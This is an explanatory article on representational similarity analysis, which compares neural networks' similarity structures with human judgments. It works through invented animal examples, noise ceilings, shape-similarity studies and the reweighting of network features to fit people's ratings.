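# Human similarity judgments as the standard for judging neural network representations

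## Comparing a network's similarities with human ones

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each input. The vector for a photograph of a cow may hold thousands of numbers, and usually no single number corresponds to anything a person would name, such as horns or grass. Researchers who want to know what a network represents therefore often compare vectors. They check which inputs produce vectors that lie close together, and then whether people find the same inputs similar.

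Psychologists, neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers have compared networks' similarities with human ones for objects, faces, colours, sounds and words. Where the two agree, a researcher may conclude that the network represents the items much as people do. A stronger conclusion is that the network has captured how the items themselves are related. The first conclusion can be true when the second is false, because people's similarity judgments do not always match the facts about the items. For example, a whale looks more like a shark than like a cow, but is much more closely related to the cow.

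### From activation vectors to a similarity matrix

The usual method is representational similarity analysis (RSA), which correlates two systems' similarity matrices for the same items. A similarity matrix is a table of how alike each pair of items is according to one source, such as a person, a network or a physical measurement. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and colleagues introduced RSA in *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) to avoid having to match brain measurements to network units. A brain scan measures small blocks of tissue, a network gives the activations of artificial units, and nobody knows which block corresponds to which unit. According to *Representational geometry*, finding that mapping is difficult and generally takes a separate set of data. RSA works without it because corresponding cells in the two matrices refer to the same pair of items, such as whale and shark.

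The underlying idea is older, and *The topology of representational geometry* credits it to Shepard and Chipman under the name "second order isomorphism". A plainer term is second-order resemblance, which means that the relations among internal states match the relations among other things. The states do not need to resemble the things themselves. For example, the vector for a whale only has to be related to the vectors for sharks and cows roughly as whales are related to sharks and cows, in whatever respect is being compared.

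To fill in the matrix, a researcher needs a measure of how close two vectors are, often the cosine of the angle between them. To compute it, the researcher multiplies the vectors number by number, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

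Take an invented layer with only three units, which produces (5, 1, 1) for a cow, (4, 0, 3) for a horse, (2, 4, 3) for a whale and (1, 5, 0) for a shark. For cow and horse the products add up to 5×4 + 1×0 + 1×3 = 23, the lengths are √27 and √25, and the cosine is 23 / (5.196 × 5) = 0.89. Repeating this for every pair gives the matrix:

| | Cow | Horse | Whale | Shark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow | 1 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
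| Horse | 0.89 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.16 |
| Whale | 0.61 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Shark | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1 |

Many studies record dissimilarity instead, for instance 1 minus the cosine. This reverses the order of the pairs but changes nothing else that matters here.

The other common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is the cosine computed after subtracting each vector's average from it. The whale-horse pair is the third most similar by cosine but the least similar by Pearson correlation, at −0.96. Using only three units exaggerates the difference, and the two measures agree closely when the averages are near zero, but researchers still have to choose between them. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, also list the Euclidean distance and a version of it that allows for noise as popular options.

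Two networks can also do the same task equally well and have different similarity matrices. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives a small example with four units that respond to directions on a circle. Each unit responds most strongly to its own preferred direction, and the four preferences are evenly spaced. If all four preferences turn by the same angle, a later layer whose weights turn with them can still recover the direction perfectly. But the similarity between the responses to two directions at right angles, measured by multiplying the responses unit by unit and summing the products, varies between 0 and 0.5 depending on how far the preferences turn.

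### Four animals, three orderings

A similarity matrix is symmetric, and its diagonal only compares each item with itself, so all the information is in the cells on one side of the diagonal. For *n* items there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 such cells, or six for four animals. The target structure is the matrix that a researcher compares the network with. Often it is a human similarity structure, built from people's ratings, choices, feature lists or classifications. It can also be a world structure, which a researcher derives from properties such as wavelength, location or evolutionary descent, without asking anyone how alike things seem.

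The table ranks the six animal pairs from most alike (1) to least alike (6). The human and network rankings are invented, and the network's follows from the cosines above. The descent column is based on real biology.

| Pair | People | Network | Evolutionary descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-horse | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Whale-shark | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Whale-cow | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Whale-horse | 4 | 3 | 2.5 |
| Shark-cow | 5 | 5 | 5 |
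| Shark-horse | 6 | 6 | 5 |

Whales descend from hoofed land mammals on the branch that also led to cattle, so whale and cow share the most recent ancestor. The horse belongs to a neighbouring branch and is equally distant from both. The shark is equally distant from all three mammals. Tied pairs each get the average of the ranks they occupy, so ranks 2 and 3 both become 2.5, and ranks 4, 5 and 6 all become 5.

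RSA usually compares ranks like these instead of raw values because, as Nili and colleagues explain, there is seldom reason to assume that a similarity of 0.8 in one system corresponds to a fixed amount in another. It is safer to assume that a model predicts only the order of the pairs. The standard measure is the Spearman correlation, which is the Pearson correlation calculated on ranks. It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*m*(*m*² − 1)), where *m* is the number of pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks.

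The human and network columns differ only in the order of whale-cow and whale-horse. The squared differences add up to 2, so the correlation is 1 − 12/210 = 0.94. Because the descent column has ties, correlations with it need the full Pearson formula, which gives 0.34 for the network and 0.43 for the people. The network therefore matches the people very closely, while both match the evolutionary tree much less well, the network slightly less than the people.

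Ties also cap the score, so no ordering without ties can correlate with this descent column above 0.93. Nili and colleagues found that the Spearman measure can favour a crude model with many ties over the true one, and they recommend Kendall's τ<sub>A</sub> instead where ties occur. This measure compares every two animal pairs, subtracts the number that the columns put in opposite orders from the number they put in the same order, and divides by the number of comparisons, which is 15 here. It gives 0.87 for network with people, 0.33 for people with descent and 0.20 for network with descent. These values are lower than the Spearman ones, but their order is the same.

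Practice varies at each of these steps. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) uses the most familiar method, with cosine distances, a Spearman correlation over the off-diagonal cells and a separate score for each participant and each network layer. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* instead uses the Pearson correlation between matrices to compare network layers with human judgments of four-sided figures. Four items are too few for a real study because four labels can be shuffled in only 24 ways, which is too few for a good test of how often shuffled labels would score as well. The toolbox of Nili and colleagues requires at least 20 items for that test.

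Full-scale studies use the same arithmetic. In *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026) asked 864 people to arrange pairs of faces on a screen, six pairs at a time, from "same person" at the bottom to the most dissimilar pair at the top. For each pair, they calculated the distance between a network's activation vectors for the two faces. They then ranked the six distances and calculated the Spearman correlation with each person's ranking.

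### The reliability ceiling

People disagree about which things are alike, so a model that gives a single answer cannot match them all. The reliability ceiling is the best score a model could reach given this disagreement. Most papers call it the noise ceiling and usually report it as a range.

Suppose that the human column above is the pooled ordering of three people, again invented:

| Pair | Person A | Person B | Person C |
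|---|---|---|---|
| Cow-horse | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Whale-shark | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Whale-cow | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Whale-horse | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Shark-cow | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Shark-horse | 6 | 5 | 6 |

The upper end of the range comes from correlating each person's ranks with the average of everyone's ranks. The three correlations are 1.00, 0.89 and 0.89, with a mean of 0.92. This is too high, because each person's own ranks are included in the average. The lower end comes from correlating each person's ranks with the average of the other two people's ranks, which gives 1.00, 0.79 and 0.79, with a mean of 0.86. This is too low, because an average of few people is a poor estimate of the whole population's judgments. The ceiling lies between 0.86 and 0.92.

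The network's correlations with the three individuals are 0.94, 0.83 and 0.71, which average 0.83. So although the network scores 0.94 against the pooled ordering, it falls a little short of the ceiling. Comparing a score against a group average with a ceiling calculated from individuals makes the network look better than the data justify, because the two are on different scales.

The upper bound has another weakness when the group is small or the data are poor. Even if people answered entirely at random, each person's answers would correlate with an average that included them, by about 1/√*n* for *n* people. *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment* (2026), which compares networks with brain responses to city scenes, calculates this correlation as 0.128 for its 61 participants. For three people it would be near 0.58. The paper also warns that "percentage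 of the ceiling", a popular way to report results, depends on which bound is the denominator. Dividing by the lower bound gave 51 percent, while a correction that doesn't use the ceiling gave a lower figure.

Networks can also score above the ceiling. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2024) used an odd-one-out task, in which a person or model sees three items and picks the one least like the other two. On triplets drawn from broadly different categories, people agreed with one another 61.92 percent of the time, while networks that the team had tuned towards human judgments matched the majority's choice 65.70 to 68.56 percent of the time. A model can agree with majorities more often than one person agrees with another, so the higher score doesn't show that the model is better than people at identifying the odd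 item.

### What a match could mean

The score of 0.94 does not show whether the network's internal states are about animals or about how people sort them. A state's content, meaning what it is about, determines what it can be right or wrong about. If the network's state for a whale is about whales, its closeness to the state for a shark might be a mistake, at least as a claim about ancestry, but if the state is about how people sort animals, the same closeness is correct.

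One explanation of the match is that animals that live and move alike have features in common, and both the network's vectors and people's judgments reflect those features. The 0.34 correlation with descent does not refute this, because descent is only one respect in which animals resemble each other. Ranking the pairs by whether both animals live in the sea or both on land puts cow-horse and whale-shark in a tie for first place, with the other four pairs tied behind them. The human and network orderings each correlate 0.83 with this ranking, the highest correlation possible for an ordering without ties.

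Another explanation is that the network tracks human judgment. Its similarities would then match the way people group animals, even where that grouping departs from every fact about the animals that a biologist could measure. This could happen directly, for example if engineers had trained the network on people's similarity choices.

The two orderings may also agree because both derive from things people made. A network learns from text, captions and labels that people wrote, and the person giving the ratings has spent a lifetime among the same kinds of material. Picture books about the sea, for example, put whales beside sharks. A network could learn to group the two from such material without observing whales or being given anyone's judgment of how alike they are.

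More than one of these can be true of the same network, and which matters most may vary between studies. Research on faces shows that they can be hard to separate with real data. When a computer generates faces from a list of numerical settings, the settings provide a world structure that doesn't depend on human judgment. Guo and colleagues report that, in earlier experiments with randomly chosen faces, several quite different neural networks and the settings themselves all came close to the human ceiling. Agreement with people on those faces therefore could not show whether a network had picked up the variables that generated the faces or only something correlated with them.

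### Where human judgment enters

Human judgment can get into a comparison at four points, and one study may have it at several of them.

Human judgments enter the comparison most plainly through the target. When the target structure consists of human ratings, odd-one-out choices or feature norms (tables of the properties that many people list for a concept, with the number who listed each), the score measures agreement with people by construction.

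Human judgment can also enter the comparison through a shared source, when the network and the target both derive from human products such as text, captions or labels. The target may then look independent of the network because no one showed the network the ratings, even though both stem from the same human habits of description.

Human judgments enter the comparison in a third way through reweighting, which rescales or linearly transforms the network's features to fit those judgments before scoring the match. In the invented layer above, halving the third number in every vector puts whale-cow back ahead of whale-horse and raises the correlation with human judgments from 0.94 to 1.00. The only reason to halve that number was to match the human ordering. Guo and colleagues left their networks unfitted because fitting often improves the match a great deal but may hide what the original training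 contributed.

Finally, the choice of items, layers and labels can determine the result. In *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) simulated two systems that transform their inputs by quite different functions. The two systems' similarities were highly correlated on a set of birds and bicycles. With the same two functions, the correlation was low on a set of dogs and airplanes. Guo and colleagues found a similar effect with faces. On randomly chosen frontal faces, they could not tell six differently trained networks apart by their agreement with people. When they generated faces on which the networks' predictions conflicted, four of the networks agreed with people clearly more than the other two did.

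Choosing a layer raises the same problem, because a network has many layers and each yields its own matrix. Researchers often report the layer that agrees best with people, which means they use the same human judgments to choose the representation and to evaluate it. Guo and colleagues avoided this by choosing each network's layer on the answers of all participants but one and scoring it on the one left out. The best layer still varied, with middle layers doing best on frontal synthetic faces and late layers on photorealistic ones. When the heads turned, some networks did best with early layers and others with late ones.

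To compare labels, a researcher has to decide what counts as the network's vector for "whale". Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that it might be the vector for the word or the average of the vectors for many examples, and that the choice can materially change which items appear similar. The average also depends on people, who first had to decide which examples were whales.

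## Judged shapes of US states and of computer-made objects

The practice of comparing two tables of similarities for the same items goes back to a 1970 study by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman. They asked people to rank the 105 possible pairs of 15 US states by similarity of shape. People ranked the pairs once from memory, given only the states' names, and once while looking at the outlines.

The two sets of judgments were much the same, and Shepard and Chipman reported that both followed identifiable properties of the states' outlines on the map. They took this as support for second-order isomorphism. On their view, the mental representation of a square need not be square, but it should be more closely related to the representation of a rectangle than to that of a green flash or the taste of a persimmon.

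Geoffrey Hinton made the same distinction when he discussed Shepard's experiments on mental rotation, which used reaction times to show that a person who imagines an object turning mentally passes through its intermediate orientations. Hinton pointed out, and Shepard recognised, that this does not show that the internal representation is laid out in space like the object.

### What the outlines stood for

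Shepard and Chipman stated their claim as one about external objects, but their main comparison was between people's similarity judgments of remembered state shapes and their judgments of outlines shown on cards. The result therefore shows that people judged the similarities among remembered shapes much as they did among seen shapes. It leaves open how either set of judgments compares with the geometry of the states.

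Shepard's own later wording fits this narrower reading. *Probabilistic Learning and Psychological Similarity* quotes him as holding that the relations among imagined objects must to some degree mirror the relations among the same objects as people directly perceive them. Others have applied the idea to objects in the world. *Depicting second-order isomorphism and "depictive" representations* (2003) describes it as a match between similarities among mental representations and similarities among real-world displays, and *Second order isomorphism*, a reinterpretation of the theory, treats it as an account of how the brain may represent relations in the world. Shepard and Chipman's evidence for this broader claim is the link between the judgments and properties of the outlines, and researchers still have to decide which properties are relevant.

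Another complication is that people have words for familiar shapes. Many Americans describe Louisiana as a boot, and they can recall that description whether they read the name or see the outline. Zettersten, Suffill and Lupyan found in *Nameability affects subjective and objective measures of visual similarity* that the verbal labels people associate with shapes predict how similar the shapes seem, both in subjective judgments and in an objective task. Some of the agreement between the names and outlines conditions could therefore come from people recalling the same descriptions in both.

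### Measuring the outlines instead

Shepard and Chipman could have added a third matrix from a purely geometric measure, for example by scaling every outline to the same area, overlaying each pair and recording how much of the area failed to overlap. If the remembered and seen rankings had correlated at 0.9 with each other but at only 0.3 with this measure, memory would have preserved the way the states look, but both rankings would have differed from the geometric one. If all three had agreed, there would have been much stronger evidence that the judgments matched the states' actual shapes.

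Such measurements were possible at the time. *The psychophysical dimensions of similarity among random shapes*, published two years before the study of states, related people's similarity judgments of 20 random shapes to measured physical factors.

Geometry does not single out one measure of similarity between shapes. Idaho and Oklahoma each have a long, narrow panhandle, which a person might well count as a likeness, but Idaho's points north and Oklahoma's points west, so the outlines overlap poorly. Colorado and Wyoming are both close to rectangles of similar proportions, so they would be similar on almost any measure.

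*Similarity among the 2D-shapes and the analysis of dissimilarity scores* (2022) reports geometric dissimilarities for 25 outlines modelled on countries. Australia and Germany were among the similar pairs, at 10.3 percent, as were Saudi Arabia and the USA, at 10.6 percent. When the researchers sent the outlines to friends and asked which looked alike, nearly everyone at first said they could find no similarity at all. The researchers could not tell whether people see similarity differently or whether the task was too hard without pieces to move around, but their informal survey does show that people may not notice a likeness between shapes with a low dissimilarity score.

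*An image-computable model of human visual shape similarity* tested whether a single dimension of shape could explain people's similarity judgments. Its model, ShapeComp, describes each outline by its position on 22 dimensions of shape variation. Nineteen people saw a sample shape with two test shapes and chose the test shape more like the sample. On each trial, the two test shapes were equally close to the sample on one dimension and differed on the others. People would have chosen at random if only that dimension mattered, but they did not. Each dimension alone also accounted for only a small part of people's similarity ratings.

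A researcher could combine all 22 dimensions into one geometric measure, but would have to decide how much weight to give each. Choosing the weights that best fit people's judgments would make the target depend on those judgments again.

### Shapes with a known arrangement

Florin Cutzu and Shimon Edelman (1996) avoided the problem of measuring existing shapes by generating their own. A computer drew each three-dimensional object from a list of numbers, called parameters, that set its shape. These numbers give the object a position in a "parameter space", as two coordinates give a town a position on a map. Cutzu and Edelman chose the numbers so that the objects' positions formed a simple flat figure, such as a triangle, a square or a star. They therefore knew the arrangement before anyone judged the objects.

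On each trial a person saw two pairs of objects, each pair revolving in its own window on a screen, and picked the pair whose objects were more alike. People were fairly consistent, with only about 4 percent of triplets of pairs being intransitive, meaning that a person ranked one pair above a second and the second above a third, but the third above the first.

To turn these choices into an arrangement, Cutzu and Edelman used multidimensional scaling. This method represents each item as a point and moves the points around until the more dissimilar pairs lie further apart. In the version that Shepard introduced in 1962 and Joseph Kruskal refined in 1964, only the order of the dissimilarities matters. With enough items, the order alone leaves the points little room to move. The usual measure of the remaining misfit is Kruskal's stress:

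stress = √( Σ(*d* − *d̂*)² / Σ*d*² )

Here *d* is the distance between two points in the solution, and *d̂* is the closest value to it that would put the pairs in the right order. A stress of 0 means the distances reproduce the order. The solution has no natural orientation or size, so a researcher has to turn, flip and rescale it before comparing it with another arrangement.

The arrangements that Cutzu and Edelman recovered closely resembled the figures they had started from. A computer model produced the same result. It was based on the theory that the brain represents objects by preserving the similarities between them, not the geometry of each one.

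They also ran a version from memory, similar to Shepard and Chipman's names condition. Six people took part in each of two experiments, one with the star and one with the triangle. Over several days, participants learned a three-letter nonsense name, such as "BON" or "POM", for each object, until they recognised the objects 90 percent of the time. They studied each object in a separate session and never saw two of the named objects side by side. After two or three days of rest, they answered questions such as whether BON was more similar to POM than TOC was to ROX. Inconsistency rose to 8 percent, but the original figures were still recognisable in the solutions. Because the names were nonsense, people could not have learned anything about the shapes from them, though they could still have invented their own descriptions.

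In these experiments, people's similarity judgments preserved an arrangement that did not come from anyone's similarity judgments. The results therefore support a claim about the world, which Shepard and Chipman's main comparison could not. People often misjudge the shape of an individual object, but they can apparently get each shape wrong and still be largely right about how the objects relate.

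Cutzu and Edelman chose the parameters, however, and that choice affects what counts as the true arrangement. Suppose one parameter sets the length of a part and another its thickness. Four objects form a square only if a certain change in length counts as equal to a certain change in thickness. Doubling the units for length turns the square into a rectangle, although the objects stay the same. The order of the objects along each parameter survives this change, so a match in order is better evidence than a match in exact proportions. The objects also varied along only two directions at a time, and the scaling placed them in a plane, so the result does not show that people would recover an arrangement that varies along ten directions at once.

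*Renewing the respect for similarity*, which draws on Edelman's work, takes a stronger view. It argues that similarity between shapes is "out there" in the world because it arises from the mathematics of describing shapes by parameters, and that some of these descriptions are provably unique. On this view, researchers should judge a representation by how faithfully it preserves the relations between the objects themselves. If the uniqueness results cover the shapes used, the experimenters' choice of parameters matters less than it seems, though they would still have to show that their parameters correspond to the unique description.

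Generated shapes also let researchers separate physical from perceived similarity in the brain. Haushofer, Livingstone and Kanwisher (2008), in *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity*, calculated the physical similarity of novel shapes from the parameters used to generate them, and measured perceived similarity by asking people whether two shapes were the same. They then compared both with patterns of activity in the lateral occipital complex, a region that responds to object shape. Patterns in the rear part of the region matched physical similarity more closely, and patterns in the front part matched perceived similarity more closely.

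Li, Liang and colleagues (2019) used similarity judgments to build the arrangement itself. They wanted a set of shapes comparable to the colour wheel, with distance around the circle corresponding to how different two shapes look. They created 360 shapes by image processing, collected similarity judgments and revised the set over seven rounds until the judged arrangement was circular. The supplement by Li (2019) describes a numerical score for circularity, with a threshold of 0.90, and notes that researchers usually assess scaling solutions by eye. A network that reproduced this circle would match people, since their judgments determined which shapes belonged in it, whereas one that reproduced Cutzu and Edelman's square would match the parameters that generated the objects.

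### Rocks rated by vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in text, can rate similarity in place of people in this kind of experiment. Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 from each of 30 geological categories. They asked several models to rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs from 1 to 9, the same scale that people had used in an earlier study. Two other networks, the image encoder of a CLIP model and the image classifier ResNet-50, do not give ratings, so the researchers used distances between their activation vectors instead.

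Sanders and colleagues then used multidimensional scaling to place the rocks in an eight-dimensional space for each model, because the earlier study had used eight dimensions for people. They rotated, shifted and stretched each model's space to fit the human one as closely as possible (Procrustes analysis), then correlated the rocks' positions in the two spaces on each dimension. Seven of the human dimensions correspond to lightness, grain size, texture, shininess, organisation, strength of colour and red-green hue, and the eighth appears to involve shape.

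Sanders and colleagues also tested whether each space could predict how people classify rocks, using another earlier experiment in which people had learned to sort 120 igneous rocks into ten categories. They used a standard model of categorisation, in which a person is more likely to put a rock in a category the closer it is to the remembered examples of that category. The similarity between two rocks is exp(−*cd*), where *d* is the distance between them in the space and *c* is a fitted parameter that controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. The basic version of the model has three fitted parameters. An extended version has 16 and adds five dimensions that people had rated.

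| Source of the space | Lightness | Red-green hue | Mean of 8 dimensions | Classification variance explained, basic | Same, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.75 | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.91 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 74.4% | 89.4% |
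| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.65 | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 55.0% | 84.0% |

The alignment step fits each model to human judgments, so it could in principle inflate the correlations. The near-zero hue scores for CLIP and ResNet-50 show that rotation and stretching cannot produce a match where a space lacks the relevant information. But they can recover information spread over several dimensions. When Sanders and colleagues gave GPT-4o's space ten dimensions instead of eight and rotated it onto the human space, its hue correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.80.

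Surprisingly, the spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's classifications better than the space built from people's own ratings. In the extended version, this advantage nearly disappears for GPT-4o and reverses for Llama 4 Scout. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the models' ratings are a cleaned-up version of human perception. Most pairs had only one or two human ratings, so noise is a plausible reason for the human space's weaker prediction. Closeness to the human dimensions doesn't fully explain how well a space predicts classifications, since Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest average correlation but predicted them less well than the human space did.

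All of these tests used targets based on human judgments: people's ratings, dimensions derived from those ratings, and the categories people chose, including their mistakes. The geological categories depend least on similarity judgments, because geologists define rock types by properties such as mineral content and how the rock formed. But Sanders and colleagues used these categories to group the ratings, and the earlier experiment used them as the categories for learners to learn. None of these tests checked whether a model's similarities matched the geological categories.

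GPT-4o's ratings may therefore fit people's classifications better for at least two reasons. They may be a less noisy version of human judgment, or they may track the rocks' visible properties more accurately than a few human ratings do. A researcher could test this directly for some dimensions, for example by calculating each photograph's average lightness from its pixels and checking whether the model's ratings or people's ratings follow it more closely. Sanders and colleagues acknowledge that their alignment does not show that models and people rely on the same low-level features of the images.

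## Rated photographs and reweighted network features

Sanders and colleagues rotated and stretched each model's space of rocks to fit human judgments before comparing the two. Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths had earlier focused on this kind of fitting in *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations* (2018). They measured how well image classifiers matched people's ratings of everyday photographs, then adjusted the networks' features to improve the match.

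The photographs came in six sets of 120: animals, automobiles, fruits, furniture, vegetables and a mixed set. More than 1,200 people rated the similarity of pairs within each set on a scale from 0 ("not similar at all") to 10 ("very similar"). Ten people rated each of the 7,140 pairs in a set, for a total of 428,400 ratings across the six sets. Averaging the ten ratings for each pair gave a human similarity matrix for each set.

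The main networks were AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet, four classifiers trained to sort 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories. For each photograph, Peterson and colleagues recorded the activation vector of the last hidden layer, just before the category scores. In VGG this vector has 4,096 numbers, or features. They measured the similarity of two photographs by multiplying their vectors number by number and adding up the products, which is the cosine without dividing by the vectors' lengths. They scored the match by R², the share of the variation in people's average ratings that the network's similarities account for. An R² of 0.58 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.76.

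VGG matched people best on all six sets, with scores from 0.19 for furniture to 0.58 for animals. The ratings helped to select VGG but were not used to compute its similarities, so these raw scores describe the network itself. However, VGG had learned from category labels that people supplied. BiGAN, which was trained on photographs without labels, matched people less well, but it also had only 200 features, so the missing labels may not be the reason.

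Even a raw score depends on how the analysis is done. *Adapting Deep Network Features to Capture Psychological Representations* (Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths, 2016) reported 0.43 for VGG in a pilot study of the animal photographs, compared with 0.58 in the 2018 study. The 2018 study first standardised the features, which normally means subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its spread. The 2016 paper mentions no such step, which may explain the difference.

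The raw similarities also missed much of the structure in the ratings. When Peterson and colleagues mapped the animals and arranged them in trees, the human ratings produced clear groups, but VGG's similarities did not.

### One weight per feature

To correct this, Peterson and colleagues gave every feature a weight. In matrix form, the raw similarities are S = FFᵀ, where F has a row for each photograph and a column for each feature. The adjusted model is

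S = FWFᵀ

Here W has one weight per feature on its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. For two photographs *i* and *j*, this means

*s*<sub>ij</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> *w*<sub>k</sub> *f*<sub>ik</sub> *f*<sub>jk</sub>

where *f*<sub>ik</sub> is the value of feature *k* for photograph *i*. With every weight at 1, this is the raw model. A larger weight makes a feature count for more, and a weight of 0 removes it. A negative weight makes two photographs less similar when both have a high value on that feature.

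Halving the third number in every animal's vector, as in the earlier invented example, gives that feature a weight of 0.25, because it halves both numbers in each product.

Peterson and colleagues found the weights by regression, using the products *f*<sub>ik</sub> *f*<sub>jk</sub> as predictors of the ratings. A regression with 4,096 weights and 7,140 ratings can easily fit noise, so they penalised large weights and held out a sixth of the pairs at a time for scoring. When they shuffled the predictors, the score never rose above 0.01, so the number of weights alone cannot explain the gains.

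| Photographs | Agreement among people | Raw | Reweighted | Reweighted, no shared photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.83 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Mixed | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Furniture | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |
| Fruits | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |

The preprint that Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017) posted under the same title gives identical figures.

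The reweighted column gives scores on held-out pairs, but the photographs in those pairs also appear in the fitting data. Each photograph belongs to 119 pairs, and about 99 of these remain in the fitting data when a sixth of the pairs are held out. The weights can therefore adapt to peculiarities of particular photographs and still score well on the held-out pairs. The stricter control prevents this by never using the same photograph for both fitting and testing.

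Under this control, most of the gain over the raw score remains for animals, but it shrinks from 0.48 to 0.16 for furniture and from 0.28 to 0.07 for automobiles. Peterson and colleagues describe the reweighted predictions as close to the agreement among people, but this holds only for new pairs made from photographs already used in the fitting. For new photographs of furniture, the model reaches 0.35, while the agreement among people is 0.65.

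### From one kind of object to another

In all 30 combinations, weights fitted to one set of photographs did worse on another set than the unweighted features did. Weights fitted to animals scored 0.02 on furniture and 0.11 on fruits. The best transfer, from the mixed set to animals, scored 0.41.

Peterson and colleagues had expected this, because each set covers only a small part of the range of possible images and so provides little evidence about the value of most features. The penalty on large weights probably makes the problem worse. It pulls a weight towards zero when keeping it would not improve the fit to the ratings, which can remove a feature that hardly varies among animals but matters for chairs.

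*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) starts from DreamSim, a model already tuned to match people's similarity judgments in general, and learns a weight for each of DreamSim's 1,792 features to match one person's judgments of 100 images. The penalty pulls the weights towards the original model instead of towards zero, so if the judgments provide no information about a feature, its weight stays roughly the same.

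Peterson and colleagues also fitted a single set of weights to all six sets of photographs, which doubled the variance explained from 30 to 60 percent. They reported that weights fitted to any five sets predicted the sixth about as well, with scores of 0.53 for animals, 0.57 for automobiles, 0.59 for the mixed set, 0.62 for furniture, and 0.63 for both fruits and vegetables.

These scores are puzzling. Weights fitted without any fruit apparently predicted the fruit ratings better than weights fitted to fruit (0.53), and better than people agreed with one another (0.57), while the score for animals was below their raw score. The six scores run in the reverse order of the reweighted scores in the table. I would expect this pattern if each score measured the fit to the five sets that stayed in, because removing the easiest set lowers the average of the rest. The paper describes the scores as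 predictions of the set left out, which may be correct, but I would not rely much on them as evidence that the same weights work for new kinds of object.

### Categories that people can learn

Peterson and colleagues next tested the weights on a different task, using 120 new photographs from each of the six domains. A clustering program divided each new set into two, three or four groups, based on either the raw or the reweighted similarities. Then 2,880 people, 40 in each of 72 conditions, each learned one of these groupings by pressing a key for each photograph and finding out whether they were right.

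People learned groups based on the reweighted VGG similarities more accurately than groups based on the raw ones. Reweighting had the opposite effect for HOG and SIFT, two older kinds of hand-designed image features. The VGG result is good evidence that the weights capture something about how people see these domains, since the photographs were new and the learners gave no ratings. But the test measured how easily people learned the groups, so it does not show whether the groups correspond to real kinds of thing.

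The 2016 pilot came closer to testing that. Peterson and colleagues trained a classifier to sort 1,740 photographs into 19 kinds of animal, including cougars and leopards. Its score fell from 0.94 with VGG's original features to 0.89 with the reweighted ones. They suggest that the reweighted features may be organised more flexibly, so that people can divide them up in several ways, and that this may make sorting into single labels less accurate. Alternatively, the fitting method, which can set weights to exactly zero, may have discarded useful features.

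### What a reweighted match is evidence of

A high reweighted score shows that the network's features contain enough information for a simple formula to recover people's ratings. It does not show that the network's own similarities follow the human pattern, because the weights were fitted to those ratings and the network itself never uses the weights. For animals, VGG's own similarities score 0.58, and reweighting its features to fit human ratings raises the score to 0.74.

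One reply is that the raw similarities are not necessarily a better measure of the network's own organisation than the reweighted ones. The pilot paper points out that a classifier's final layer already weights the features to choose a category, and so treats the features as "ingredients for a transformation". This is a fair objection to relying on raw scores alone, but the weights fitted to the ratings, unlike those in the final layer, are not part of the network.

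Peterson and colleagues also compare reweighting to human attention. Psychologists have long modelled people as giving more weight to some dimensions than others, depending on the task. Someone comparing fruits might attend to colour and ignore whether something has legs. VGG has to tell 1,000 very different categories apart, so some of its features would probably matter more, and others less, when all the photographs show fruit. On this view, the network may be closer to people than its raw scores indicate.

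The comparison with attention fits the poor transfer between image sets, since people would attend to different features in fruit and in furniture. It fits the pooled result less well, because a single set of weights doubled the variance explained even though it could not change with the kind of object. Attention also cannot easily explain negative weights, because ignoring a feature would only reduce its weight to zero, while a negative weight implies that sharing the feature makes two things less alike.

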